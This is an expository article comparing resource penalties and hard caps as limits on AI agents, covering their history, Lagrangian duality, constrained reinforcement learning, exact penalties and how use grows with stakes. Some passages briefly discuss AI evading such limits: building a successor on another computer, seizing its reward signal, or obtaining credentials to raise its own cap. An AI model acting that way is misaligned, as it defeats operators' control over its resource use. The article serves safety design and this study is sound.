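# Resource Penalties and Hard Caps as Limits on AI Agents

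## What resource penalties and hard caps are

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or buying something, and using the result of each to choose the next. Every step uses up resources. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's budgets into internal ones, for its own computation, and external ones, for its actions. Operators usually count a language model's computation in tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. They may count actions in tool calls, dollars or hours.

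Without a limit on total spending, an agent's costs can grow large. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents overran their budgets. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before an operator notices. Khan specifically looked for overruns, so the catalogue shows that the failure recurs across independent projects, but not how common it is.

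An operator can limit how much of a resource an agent uses with a resource penalty or a hard cap. A resource penalty subtracts a little from the agent's objective, the score it works to raise, for every unit used. A hard cap cuts the agent off at a fixed amount, using a mechanism the agent does not control.

Resource penalties and hard caps can produce the same behaviour, and some systems use both. Their effects differ when the agent could gain by getting round the limit, or when resources run short before the work is done. They also combine differently with an impact penalty, which penalises the agent for changing the world more than the task requires.

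### Where the idea comes from

People worried about how many resources an AI might use well before they paid for tokens, and the worry starts from the theory of rational choice. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is according to the agent's objective. Since an agent seldom knows what its actions will lead to, it works with expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and an expected-utility maximiser follows the policy with the highest expected utility. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, utility is the reward assigned by the training process.

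That definition does not keep effort in proportion to the job. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. A few buckets should be enough, but the broomstick can never be certain that it has succeeded, because a camera might be faulty or a memory corrupt. Another bucket always raises the probability of success slightly, so an agent that maximises expected utility, with no penalty for using buckets, keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital suggests changing the decision rule so that the agent accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This removes the pressure to keep pouring but does not rule out flooding the workshop, which also meets the threshold.

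*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post from no later than September 2015, compares two ways to limit an AI's resources. The first is to cap them from outside with slower processors and less memory, but nobody knows how much computing power the task needs or how much is dangerous. One could run the AI repeatedly, with a little more power each time, until it succeeds. The post proposes instead to put a penalty on computing power into the AI's utility function. Asked for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips, the AI would minimise the time it takes to reach a plan with a 90% chance of working, and then stop.

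The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the more general rationale in *Limited AGI*, an entry last updated in February 2017. He wrote that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that only carries out tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. Its designers can then avoid running a dangerous search, which is easier than making sure that the search returns a safe answer. The entry also lists obstacles. More power helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress power-seeking throughout the system. They also cannot easily weaken one ability when all the abilities come from the same general architecture.

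In March 2018 another forum post, *The advantage of not being open-ended*, gave figures for such a task. An AI gets 10,000 processor cycles to propose how it will divide its effort between improving itself and improving a chess program. Once it has approval, it gets 10 million cycles to do both. A commenter replied that a finite budget does not help much if the goal stays open-ended. An AI told to make the chess program as good as possible would still look for ways around the limit, for instance by building a successor on another computer. The commenter advised choosing goals that need only limited resources.

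### The two definitions

Let x be the number of units of a resource that the agent uses, and V(x) the expected value, in reward or utility, that it can get from the task by using them. The two limits then pose different problems:

- Resource penalty: choose x to maximise V(x) − c·x.
- Hard cap: choose x to maximise V(x), subject to x ≤ B.

The penalty rate, c, is the reward or utility that the agent loses per unit of resource it uses. The agent can use any amount, weighing this loss against the rest of its objective. Under a hard cap, it can use up to B units without penalty but no more, however much another unit would improve its objective. A cap is binding if the agent would use more without it. The gain from one more unit is then the cap's shadow price, which links the two formulas.

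Both limits also need a meter to measure x, and they apply only to what the meter measures. A cap on tokens, for example, does not limit how much time the agent takes.

The second formula describes an agent that knows B and plans around it, but the cap works whether or not the agent knows about it. An agent that doesn't know follows the same policy it would have followed without a cap and stops partway through its task when it reaches B, perhaps without a useful result.

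A hard cap holds in every run, so it is also stricter than the constraint in the standard textbook model, the constrained Markov decision process. In that model, an agent makes a sequence of decisions to maximise expected reward while keeping its expected costs below set limits. Because expected costs are averages, one run can exceed a limit if others stay far enough below it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that an agent trained under one pooled constraint can exceed its tight budgets and compensate by staying well under its generous ones.

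### In the objective, in the prompt, or outside the agent

The word "budget" refers to limits in three different places, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens when the agent exceeds each one.

A resource penalty in an agent's objective lowers its score for using a resource but lets it keep working. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), for example, penalizes time in the training objective, so a slow experiment is worthwhile only if its results justify the extra time. The paper contrasts this with budgeted bandits, an older family of problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions that use up a resource, with a hard cap on the total it can use.

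A limit is an advisory budget if the agent is told about it but nothing happens when the agent exceeds it. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, calls the feature "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The operator sets a number of tokens for a whole job, and the model sees a running countdown, which it uses to pace itself. It may still overrun, for instance when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing it. A separate setting imposes a hard cap by cutting off the model's output at a fixed length, but this cap applies to each request. A long job can consist of many requests, so the cap does not limit the job as a whole.

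A limit enforced by software outside the agent forces the agent to stop. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, built a simple version for an agent that repaired faulty Python programs over several turns. Before each turn, the software added the tokens used so far, the tokens the model would have to read next, and a reserve of 512 tokens for its answer. If the total exceeded the cap, the software ended the run.

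Nabi and colleagues varied the announcement and the enforcement of a cap separately to measure the effect of each. They ran 136 repair tasks four times under each condition, with a cap of 1,532 tokens. With no cap stated or enforced, the agent used an average of 10,088 tokens per run. When the prompt stated the cap but nothing enforced it, the agent still used 9,281, about six times the cap, so the advisory budget barely limited this agent. With enforcement, the average fell to 609 tokens if the prompt mentioned the cap and 630 if it did not. The model was a fairly small open one, and a stronger model might follow a stated cap more closely. The averages without enforcement are also somewhat low, because a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens ended about a quarter of those runs.

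One system can have a limit in all three places. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to make fewer tool calls, uses a hard cap to limit the calls an agent can make on a task. Below the cap, each call lowers the reward, and it does so more on tasks that should need fewer calls. A call counts as a third of the budget on a task that should need three calls, and as a tenth on one that should need ten. The user can also put a low or high "effort" tag in the prompt, and the agent trains under a different trade-off for each tag.

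### Hard cases

A penalty can look a lot like a cap. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a language model to plan the synthesis of chemicals and lets it call a prediction model 20 times without penalty. Each further call reduces the reward by 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.3. The threshold resembles a budget, but the agent can exceed it by accepting a lower reward. From the 36th call on, further calls add no penalty.

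Suppose the designer instead sets a very large penalty, K, for exceeding B by any amount. The agent then overruns only if doing so would add more than K to the value of its work. If K is greater than anything the task could be worth, a perfect maximiser behaves exactly as though it had a cap. The limit is still a resource penalty, because it depends on K outweighing the value of an overrun. It fails if the value at stake is larger than the designer assumed, or if the agent miscounts. If K is infinite, an agent that is never completely certain of anything will give every policy some tiny chance of an overrun. Every policy then scores minus infinity, and the agent has no way to choose between them.

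A cap that an operator raises on request is harder to classify. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to a spending limit on Anthropic's agent platform, gives an example in which an agent starts work on a market report with a cap of $0.10. The platform checks spending between requests to the model and lets the last request finish, so the session pauses at $0.12. By then the agent has made eleven tool calls but has not written the report. The operator raises the cap to $5, and the agent resumes where it stopped and finishes at $1.83.

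This is a hard cap, despite the two cents of overshoot, because the agent could not continue until someone else allowed it to, however much the report was worth in its objective. But whether the cap stays hard depends on who makes that decision. Avilla notes that a supervising program can do so instead of a person. If the supervisor approves every request, the agent can have as much as it likes, and the cap becomes a small penalty, which is having to ask. And if the agent can obtain the credentials that change the cap, the cutoff is no longer outside the agent.

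Agents respect some caps only because they were trained to. Lamb and colleagues told agents their total and remaining budgets at every turn, trained them with various rewards, and then let them run with no cutoff. They call the share of runs that still finished within budget "natural compliance". Training raised it considerably. Before training, the larger of their two models kept to its token budgets less than half the time. One of the strictest rewards gave −1 for any overrun, 0 for a failure within budget and 1 for a success within budget. It generally produced the best compliance, but no reward achieved perfect compliance at every budget and in every setting.

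By the definitions above, these agents have an advisory budget after training, which they habitually follow. No cutoff enforces it, and the agents no longer receive a reward that overspending could reduce. They may follow the budget very reliably, but how reliably has to be measured.

### A reward in training and a goal afterwards

That last result shows that "resource penalty" is ambiguous, because it can mean a deduction from the training reward or something the agent itself tries to avoid. A perfect maximiser of the strict reward would never overrun, because it could always score higher by giving up in time, but the trained agents sometimes overran. Training uses the reward to adjust the model, and the model may end up pursuing something else. An agent penalised for using tokens might come to try to save them, but it might just as well learn a habit of giving short answers or a rule about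 stopping when the countdown gets low.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes a related distinction between a learner whose only goal is to maximise its expected reward and an agent whose utility function values states of affairs in the world. The learner may seize control of its own reward signal, and any resource penalty in that signal would then no longer limit it. For the second agent, a resource penalty is part of what it values. Current language-model agents may not fit either description neatly.

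A claim about penalties can concern either the training reward or the finished agent's goal, and the difference matters. Theoretical arguments about what an agent would do for a large enough prize concern the goal. Training experiments vary the reward and observe behaviour. Caps have a smaller version of the same ambiguity, since a cutoff during training can act as a penalty when unfinished work earns no reward.

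### A running example

A small example illustrates most of the theory. An agent has one task, at which it either succeeds or fails. Its objective assigns a value of S, called the stakes, to success and zero to failure. If the agent uses x units of a resource, such as hours of computing time, its chance of success is x/(1+x).

One unit gives the agent a 1/2 chance of success. Three units give 3/4, nine give 9/10, and ninety-nine give 99/100. Each additional unit raises the chance by less than the one before, but the chance never reaches 1. Like the broomstick, an agent without any limit therefore does best by using all it can get.

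With a resource penalty at rate c, the agent chooses x to maximise S·x/(1+x) − c·x. With a hard cap at B, it maximises S·x/(1+x) subject to x ≤ B. The example assumes that the agent knows the formula for its chances and that the meter is accurate.

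## When a penalty and a cap produce the same behaviour

Suppose the stakes in the running example are 100. An agent with a penalty of 1 per unit uses nine units, and so does an agent with a hard cap of nine. Using x units gives an expected value of 100·x/(1+x), so each further unit adds less than the one before. The slope of that curve, the rate at which value rises with use, is 100/(1+x)². It falls from 25 at one unit to 6.25 at three and 1 at nine, where it equals the penalty.

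The penalised agent keeps using units while the slope exceeds the penalty rate. At a rate of 1, it stops at nine units, where its 90% chance of success is worth 90 and the penalty of 9 reduces its score to 81. The capped agent has no penalty, and because the slope never reaches zero, it uses all nine units it is allowed. Both agents therefore behave in the same way, although the capped agent scores 90.

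Every cap in this example has a matching penalty rate, S/(1+B)²:

| Hard cap (B) | Chance of success | Matching penalty rate (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 6.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.01 |

These pairs of rates and caps match only at stakes of 100, so a designer who is unsure of the stakes cannot tell which rate matches which cap.

### Lagrange multipliers and the shadow price

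The matching rate is a Lagrange multiplier, a device for turning a problem with a limit into one without. Instead of forbidding use above B, the method adds a term to the objective:

L(x, λ) = V(x) − λ·(x − B)

L subtracts λ, the multiplier, from V(x) for each unit the agent uses above B and adds λ for each unit below B left unused. The amount λ·B is the same whatever the agent does, so the x that maximises L also maximises V(x) − λ·x, which is the objective in the resource penalty problem with λ as the penalty rate. Solving the capped problem this way means finding a λ at which the agent chooses to stay within B.

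That λ equals the shadow price, the gain in the agent's objective per unit of a small increase in the cap B. Raising B lets the agent change x, but near the best x a small change makes almost no difference to L. It also relaxes the limit, which adds λ to L for each extra unit. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the name with a firm that makes goods from a limited stock of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit, which is the extra profit that unit would bring. Similarly, a capped agent's shadow price shows how much reason it might have to seek another unit.

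A shadow price is a slope, so it is exact only for small changes. Raising the cap from nine units to ten adds about 0.91 to the agent's expected value, slightly less than the shadow price of 1.

A cap that does not bind has a shadow price of zero. *Convex Optimization* calls this rule complementary slackness. Suppose the agent already faces a penalty of 1 per unit, so it stops at nine units. Adding a cap of 20 would change nothing, and neither would raising that cap to 21. A cap of four would bind. The slope at four units is 4, and the penalty already offsets 1 of that, so the cap's shadow price is 3.

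Multipliers also give a test for whether a matching rate exists. For any λ of zero or more, the highest possible L is at least as large as the best value under the cap, because an agent within the cap keeps V(x) and may also get a refund. The highest L is therefore an upper bound on what a capped agent can achieve. With a cap of nine, the bound is 100 for a λ of 4 and 92.5 for a λ of 0.25. For a λ of 1 it is 90, which is what the capped agent achieves.

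Finding the lowest such bound is called the dual problem, and the difference between that bound and the best capped value is the duality gap. When the gap is zero, strong duality holds, and at the right penalty rate the capped agent's choice is also one of the penalised agent's best choices. Boyd and colleagues give conditions that guarantee a zero gap. For a single resource, each extra unit must add no more value than the one before it, and the agent must be able to use strictly less than the limit. The running example meets both conditions.

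### A cap that no penalty rate can match

The match fails when returns increase. Suppose an agent has three plans and a cap of 10:

| Plan | Units used | Value | Score at c = 0.4 | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The capped agent chooses B, the best plan within the cap, but no penalty rate makes a penalised agent choose B. B does at least as well as A only if the rate is at most 0.4, and at least as well as C only if the rate is at least 0.6. The penalised agent chooses C when the rate is below 0.5 and A when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between them.

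The first ten units add 4 and the next ten add 6, so a penalty rate that makes the first ten worth using also makes the next ten worth using. An agent's work could easily follow this pattern. The agent might need to read a large program before it can fix anything, so the early units add little by themselves.

Whatever plan an agent chooses under a penalty, a cap set at the amount of the resource that plan uses would have led to the same choice. Everett (1963) established this for any objective and any set of options in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Any other plan within that cap would incur no larger a penalty, so if it had a higher value, it would also have had a higher score and the agent would have picked it instead. The chosen plan is therefore the best available within the cap.

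Caps can therefore produce every behaviour that a constant penalty rate can, and some others. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, warned that many practical problems have no suitable multiplier, although one may come close enough to be useful. With only three plans, the penalised agent uses either twice its allowance or nothing, but if there were many plans spread closely between A and C, its use might be close enough to the allowance that the difference would not matter.

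### Limits on the average and limits on every run

In the three-plan example, the lowest bound from any multiplier is 5, at a λ of 0.5, but the capped agent achieves only 4. A lottery between plans A and C explains the gap. An agent that picks between them with a fair coin uses 10 units on average and gets an average value of 5, more than B gives. But half of its runs use 20 units, which breaks a per-run cap of 10.

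Whether the lottery is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. A company that pays one monthly bill for thousands of runs may care only about the average, and should then prefer the lottery to B. Brooks and Geoffrion made the same point about randomised plans, arguing that where such plans make sense, the problem's formulation should have allowed them from the start. An operator who wants to limit what any single run can do needs to rule out the lottery, which a hard cap does.

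In a constrained Markov decision process, by contrast, the limits apply to averages. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Every step yields a reward and one or more costs, such as tokens used. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. The totals usually give less weight to later steps. This is the definition that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, with a separate limit for each cost.

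This model already includes lotteries. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes the classical way to solve it when there are finitely many states and actions. The solver chooses how often each action occurs in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so an even blend of two policies has a reward and a cost halfway between theirs. Blending therefore fills in the dip between A and C, which removes the duality gap.

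A matching penalty rate then exists, but it may not determine what the agent does. In the three-plan example the rate is 0.5, and at that rate A, C and every lottery between them score the same, so the agent can choose the even lottery but has no reason to prefer it.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a less artificial case in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. These requirements are minimums, but the mathematics is the same as for caps. Suppose each step at the base earns 1, and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. That leaves half its time for the two regions, which together need two thirds. If one region's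 weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't favour the right policy, which picks at random between the two moves available at each step.

### A penalty rate that adapts

Designers seldom know the shadow price in advance, so many training methods learn it. After each round of training, the method compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

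new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(average cost − d))

The step size, η, sets how fast the multiplier changes. An overrun raises it, and unused budget lowers it towards zero.

This is still a resource penalty, because the agent can use any amount at the current penalty rate, and the limit affects it only through changes in that rate. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, points out that a fixed penalty is the same procedure with η set to zero.

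Learning the rate does not make the agent choose plan B either. If the rate starts at 0.45 and the step size is 0.01, the agent chooses C and uses 20 units, 10 over the limit, so the rate rises to 0.55. The agent then chooses A and uses nothing, so the rate falls back to 0.45 and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Its average use is 10 and its average value is 5, as in the lottery, and every second run breaks a per-run cap of 10.

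Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same switching in their monitoring problem. The agent did not spend exactly the required third of its time in a region in any single round, though it averaged a third over all rounds. So one cannot stop training, freeze the multiplier and expect the policy to comply. They proposed training the agent for a range of multipliers and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen short, and the agent changes its behaviour when the shortfall grows. They proved that this method meets the limits with probability one in the long run, but the agent may still violate them over any short stretch.

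A learned multiplier can also lag behind the agent's abilities. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while mostly staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a learned multiplier, the robot roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training. Then it learned to run, and its time outside the zone rose sharply before the multiplier had adjusted enough. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the agents within their limits but could greatly reduce their reward.

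### Putting the remaining budget into the agent's state

When a limit applies to every run, the agent's policy needs to account for how much of the budget is left. An agent with 50 tokens left should often act differently from one with 5,000 left, even if their situations are otherwise the same. A policy that depends only on the state of the task cannot make that distinction.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at the full budget, d, and falls by the cost of each step. If the remaining budget drops below zero, the agent incurs an infinite loss. An optimal policy with a finite expected loss therefore stays within budget with probability one, and Sootla and colleagues proved that it is also the best policy that does so.

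A method in which agents track their remaining budget was tested on simulated control tasks where entering unsafe positions incurred costs. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, two established methods for limiting average cost kept the average within budget, but individual runs varied widely because the agents had learned to incur high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. Some runs had costs about as high as those of an agent with no limit. The agents that tracked their remaining budget stayed within it much more consistently and had the best overall performance.

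Sootla and colleagues then hid the remaining budget from the agent but kept the loss for exceeding it. On the double pendulum, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed considerably worse, apparently because it could not tell how close it was to the limit. On a simpler pendulum, where every run started from nearly the same position, hiding the budget made little difference.

Tracking the budget also lets one agent work under several limits. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those amounts, though a few runs went over budget. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits more reliably. Lamb and colleagues used the same idea when they showed language-model agents their remaining budgets. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a follow-up to the pendulum work,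 argues that the state should include the remaining budget under average limits too.

An agent trained with a large penalty can still exceed its budget. A computer cannot train on an infinite loss, so Sootla and colleagues used a large finite loss for each step after the budget ran out. On the double pendulum, raising this loss from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced a few additional overruns, which they attributed to numerical problems in training. In a more complicated navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the limit. These agents, like those that Lamb and colleagues trained, have no cutoff that stops them when the budget runs out.

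### How fixed penalties fail in practice

Achiam and colleagues also tested fixed penalties on the ant. They subtracted the cost of leaving the safe zone, multiplied by a coefficient of 1, 5 or 50, from the reward for running in a circle. With a coefficient of 1, the ant earned the reward but incurred very high costs. With 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. Their own method, which computes a new multiplier at every update, brought the cost almost directly to the limit.

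The jump from one extreme to the other resembles the three-plan example, but the experiment doesn't rule out that some coefficient would have worked. It included none between 1 and 5, and at 5 the ant may have failed because the penalty discouraged it from exploring before it had learned to run. The experiment does show that two coefficients a factor of five apart can be badly wrong in opposite directions.

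Ramirez and colleagues make three objections to fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. First, there may be no correct coefficient. In their example, the task is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below a limit. Any coefficient under 1 gives a solution that exceeds the limit, and any coefficient over 1 reduces sin(x) to zero, however high the limit is. A learned multiplier finds the right answer, but only with added damping to stop it oscillating.

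Their second objection is that tuning a coefficient can take several training runs. A coefficient sets a trade-off, and the designer has to train a model to find out what level of use it leads to. In one test, the goal was to train a neural network with half its parameters removed. A systematic search for the right coefficient took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one. In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. Fourteen left the average at 54% or less and the other six raised it to 75% or more, so none hit the target. With a learned multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried hit it. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the coefficient that came closest to it. They acknowledge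 that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a coefficient that worked.

The third objection concerns accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient may relax the limit as much as raising a cap from 10 to 15 does, but it looks like routine tuning, whereas the higher cap is visibly looser.

These arguments are good when the agent must not exceed a fixed amount, but weaker when the operator only wants to avoid waste. If a token costs a known sum and the value of the task is measured in the same currency, the token's price is the right penalty rate, and there is no target level to miss. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences. They also concede that a model which meets a constraint in training may violate it on new data, so even a well-trained constraint cannot replace a cutoff.

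### Charging only for the overrun

Ramirez and colleagues exempt one kind of penalty from their criticism: a penalty on the violation itself. In the notation used here, it gives the agent the objective

V(x) − κ·max(0, x − B)

The penalty is zero for use up to B and κ for each unit beyond it. If κ is high enough, this is an exact penalty, meaning that it has the same solutions as the cap. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved this for the problem their method solves at each training update, provided κ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues proved a similar result where returns do not increase and the constraint is convex, so that blending two permitted policies gives another permitted one.

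In the running example with a limit of nine, the multiplier is 1, so the agent uses exactly nine units at any κ of 1 or more. If κ is below 1, the agent exceeds the limit. At 0.25, for example, it uses 19 units. An ordinary penalty holds the agent to nine units only if its rate is exactly 1.

An exact penalty can select plan B. If the penalty applies only to units above 10, A scores 0, B scores 4 and C scores 10 − 10κ. B scores highest whenever κ is above 0.6, which is what the agent gains per unit by moving from B to C. The failure in the three-plan example therefore comes from charging the same rate from the first unit. To rule out the lottery, the designer must also charge for the overrun in each run. A charge on average use above 10 would not penalise the lottery, because its average use is exactly 10.

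The shape of the penalty also matters. If it grows with the square of the overrun, a very small overrun adds almost no penalty. At nine units the agent still gains at a rate of 1 from using more, so it always goes slightly over. Zhang and colleagues note that squared penalties match the constraint exactly only as the penalty goes to infinity.

The designer still doesn't know the shadow price that κ has to exceed. An extremely high κ is safe in theory, but Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst-case error of their training method grows in proportion to κ. They either raised κ gradually or rescaled the rewards and costs so that one value worked across tasks. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) confirms that exceeding the largest multiplier is enough. It also explains why a usual way of estimating that multiplier, solving a simplified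 version of the problem, is impractical for machine learning, which may involve millions of variables and only noisy estimates of the slopes.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) combine a learned multiplier with a charge for overruns to address the lag that affected the ant. The multiplier is too low when an overrun begins and often too high after it ends, so costs swing back and forth across the limit. The added charge is stronger where changing the policy barely affects the cost, and weaker where a small change could overshoot. Because the charge applies only while the average cost is over the limit, they could prove that the modified problem keeps the same candidate solutions as the original.

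In a comparison with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, CSPO earned the highest reward of any method that kept to the limit on all four navigation tasks. Its results on the running tasks were more mixed, and on HalfCheetah at least three methods that kept to the limit earned clearly more. On the three running tasks with separately reported recovery times, CSPO took between about two and seven rounds of training on average to get back within the limit. It responds only once the average cost is too high, so it shortens overruns during training but doesn't prevent them.

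## Why large stakes outweigh a fixed penalty

At a penalty rate of 1, the agent in the running example uses nine units, but only because success is worth 100. If success is worth more, the same agent at the same rate uses more. This objection to resource penalties rests on four premises:

- The agent maximises the expected value of its task minus the penalty.
- The designer fixes the penalty rate in advance.
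- Some tasks, or some contingencies within a task, have much larger stakes than others.
- More resources still raise the chance of success.

If all four hold, use grows with the stakes. In the running example the agent stops where the slope of its expected value, S/(1+x)², equals the penalty rate, which gives

x = √(S/c) − 1

At a rate of 1, the results are:

| Stakes (S) | Units used | Chance of success | Penalty as a share of the stakes |
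|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99% | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 99.9% | about 0.1% |

A higher penalty rate delays the growth in resource use but doesn't stop it. At a rate of 100, the agent does nothing when the stakes are 100, but it still uses 99 units when the stakes are a million.

Operators often want an agent to use more resources when the stakes are higher. If success is worth a million, going from nine units to 999 adds 990 to the penalty and 99,000 to the expected value, so a cap of nine would be a bad mistake. The growth in resource use is a problem when the limit has a purpose that the penalty doesn't account for, such as restricting what any single run can do, or when the stakes in the agent's objective are wrong.

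### How fast use grows

The square root comes from the shape of the returns curve. Suppose instead that each unit allows one attempt with an independent 1/2 chance of working, so each attempt halves the chance of overall failure. At a penalty rate of 1, the agent then uses about 6 units at stakes of 100 and 19 at stakes of a million. Use grows only with the logarithm of the stakes, so a fixed penalty works almost as well as a cap.

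Which curve is realistic depends partly on what the agent knows about its task's difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines language models that made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across problems fell much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems with tiny success rates stayed unsolved even after many attempts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after k attempts is 1/(k+1), the formula in the running example. The exponential curve therefore applies when the agent knows how hard its task is, and the slower curve applies when, as far as the agent knows, the task could have any difficulty.

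Resource use grows even faster with the stakes when more of the problems are very hard. If the chance of failure falls in proportion to 1/x^b, where x is resource use, then use grows roughly as S^(1/(1+b)), where S is the stakes. A hundredfold increase in the stakes multiplies use by about 22 when b is 1/2, compared with 10 in the running example, where b is 1.

These figures are for an agent that decides on its number of attempts beforehand. An agent that can see whether each attempt worked stops at the first success. It averages only about 5 attempts at stakes of 100 and 14 at stakes of a million, so an operator who watched only the average would hardly notice the change in stakes. But if its attempts keep failing, the agent continues until the next attempt's chance of working, multiplied by the stakes, falls below the penalty. That chance is 1/(k+2) after k failures, so the agent gives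 up after about 100 attempts at stakes of 100 and about a million attempts at stakes of a million.

Measurements on current agents suggest an even slower curve over the range tested. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Success rose by about the same absolute amount each time AISI doubled the budget, although its samples were too small to fix the curve precisely. Under returns like these, use grows in direct proportion to the stakes until the curve flattens. The table compares the three curves at a penalty rate of 1, assuming for the last that each doubling adds five percentage points, starting from zero at one unit:

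| Stakes | Failure halves with each unit | Running example | Each doubling adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 99 | 721 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 999 | 72,135 |

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance reaches a plateau past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examines. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment that made two models keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped. The first tokens helped a lot, but reasoning beyond 12,000 tokens lowered accuracy. An agent that knew this would stop there whatever the stakes. The plateau is still a poor substitute for a limit, because MIRI also finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time.

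### Whether current agents weigh costs this way

The first premise describes an ideal maximiser. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game. GPT-4.1 would accept about 7.6 tokens instead of the gamble, whereas GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. Newer models generally came closer to maximising expected value, but Claude Opus 5 was an exception, being more risk-averse and more sensitive to context. These were mostly hypothetical bets at even odds, and the researchers warn that the answers may not predict what an agent does in a real task.

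Agents fit the ideal less well in how they spend their own computation. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different reasoning-effort settings. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest, and the largest increase for any model was 42-fold. An agent that compared each further step with its price would have cut back on the easy tasks, but these agents behaved more as though the setting multiplied what they would otherwise have spent. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) similarly reports that when an agent moved from high to maximum effort, 81% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

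So the stakes argument describes how a capable optimiser would behave better than it describes how today's agents behave. Today's agents also overspend for other reasons, and setting the correct penalty rate in the objective would not necessarily stop them.

### Limiting what the task can be worth

One repair is to put an upper limit on the value of the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use it for an AI with the utility function

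U = u − μR

where u is the utility from the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If u had no limit, the AI might accept a large penalty in exchange for a large enough gain. They therefore bound u, and want the AI to be able to get close to the maximum without much difficulty. R has no upper limit.

The same reasoning works for resources. If the task is worth between 0 and M and the penalty is c per unit, the agent never uses more than M/c units, because beyond that point it would score higher by doing nothing. When M is 100 and c is 1, the ceiling is 100 units for any returns curve, and the agent in the running example stops at nine.

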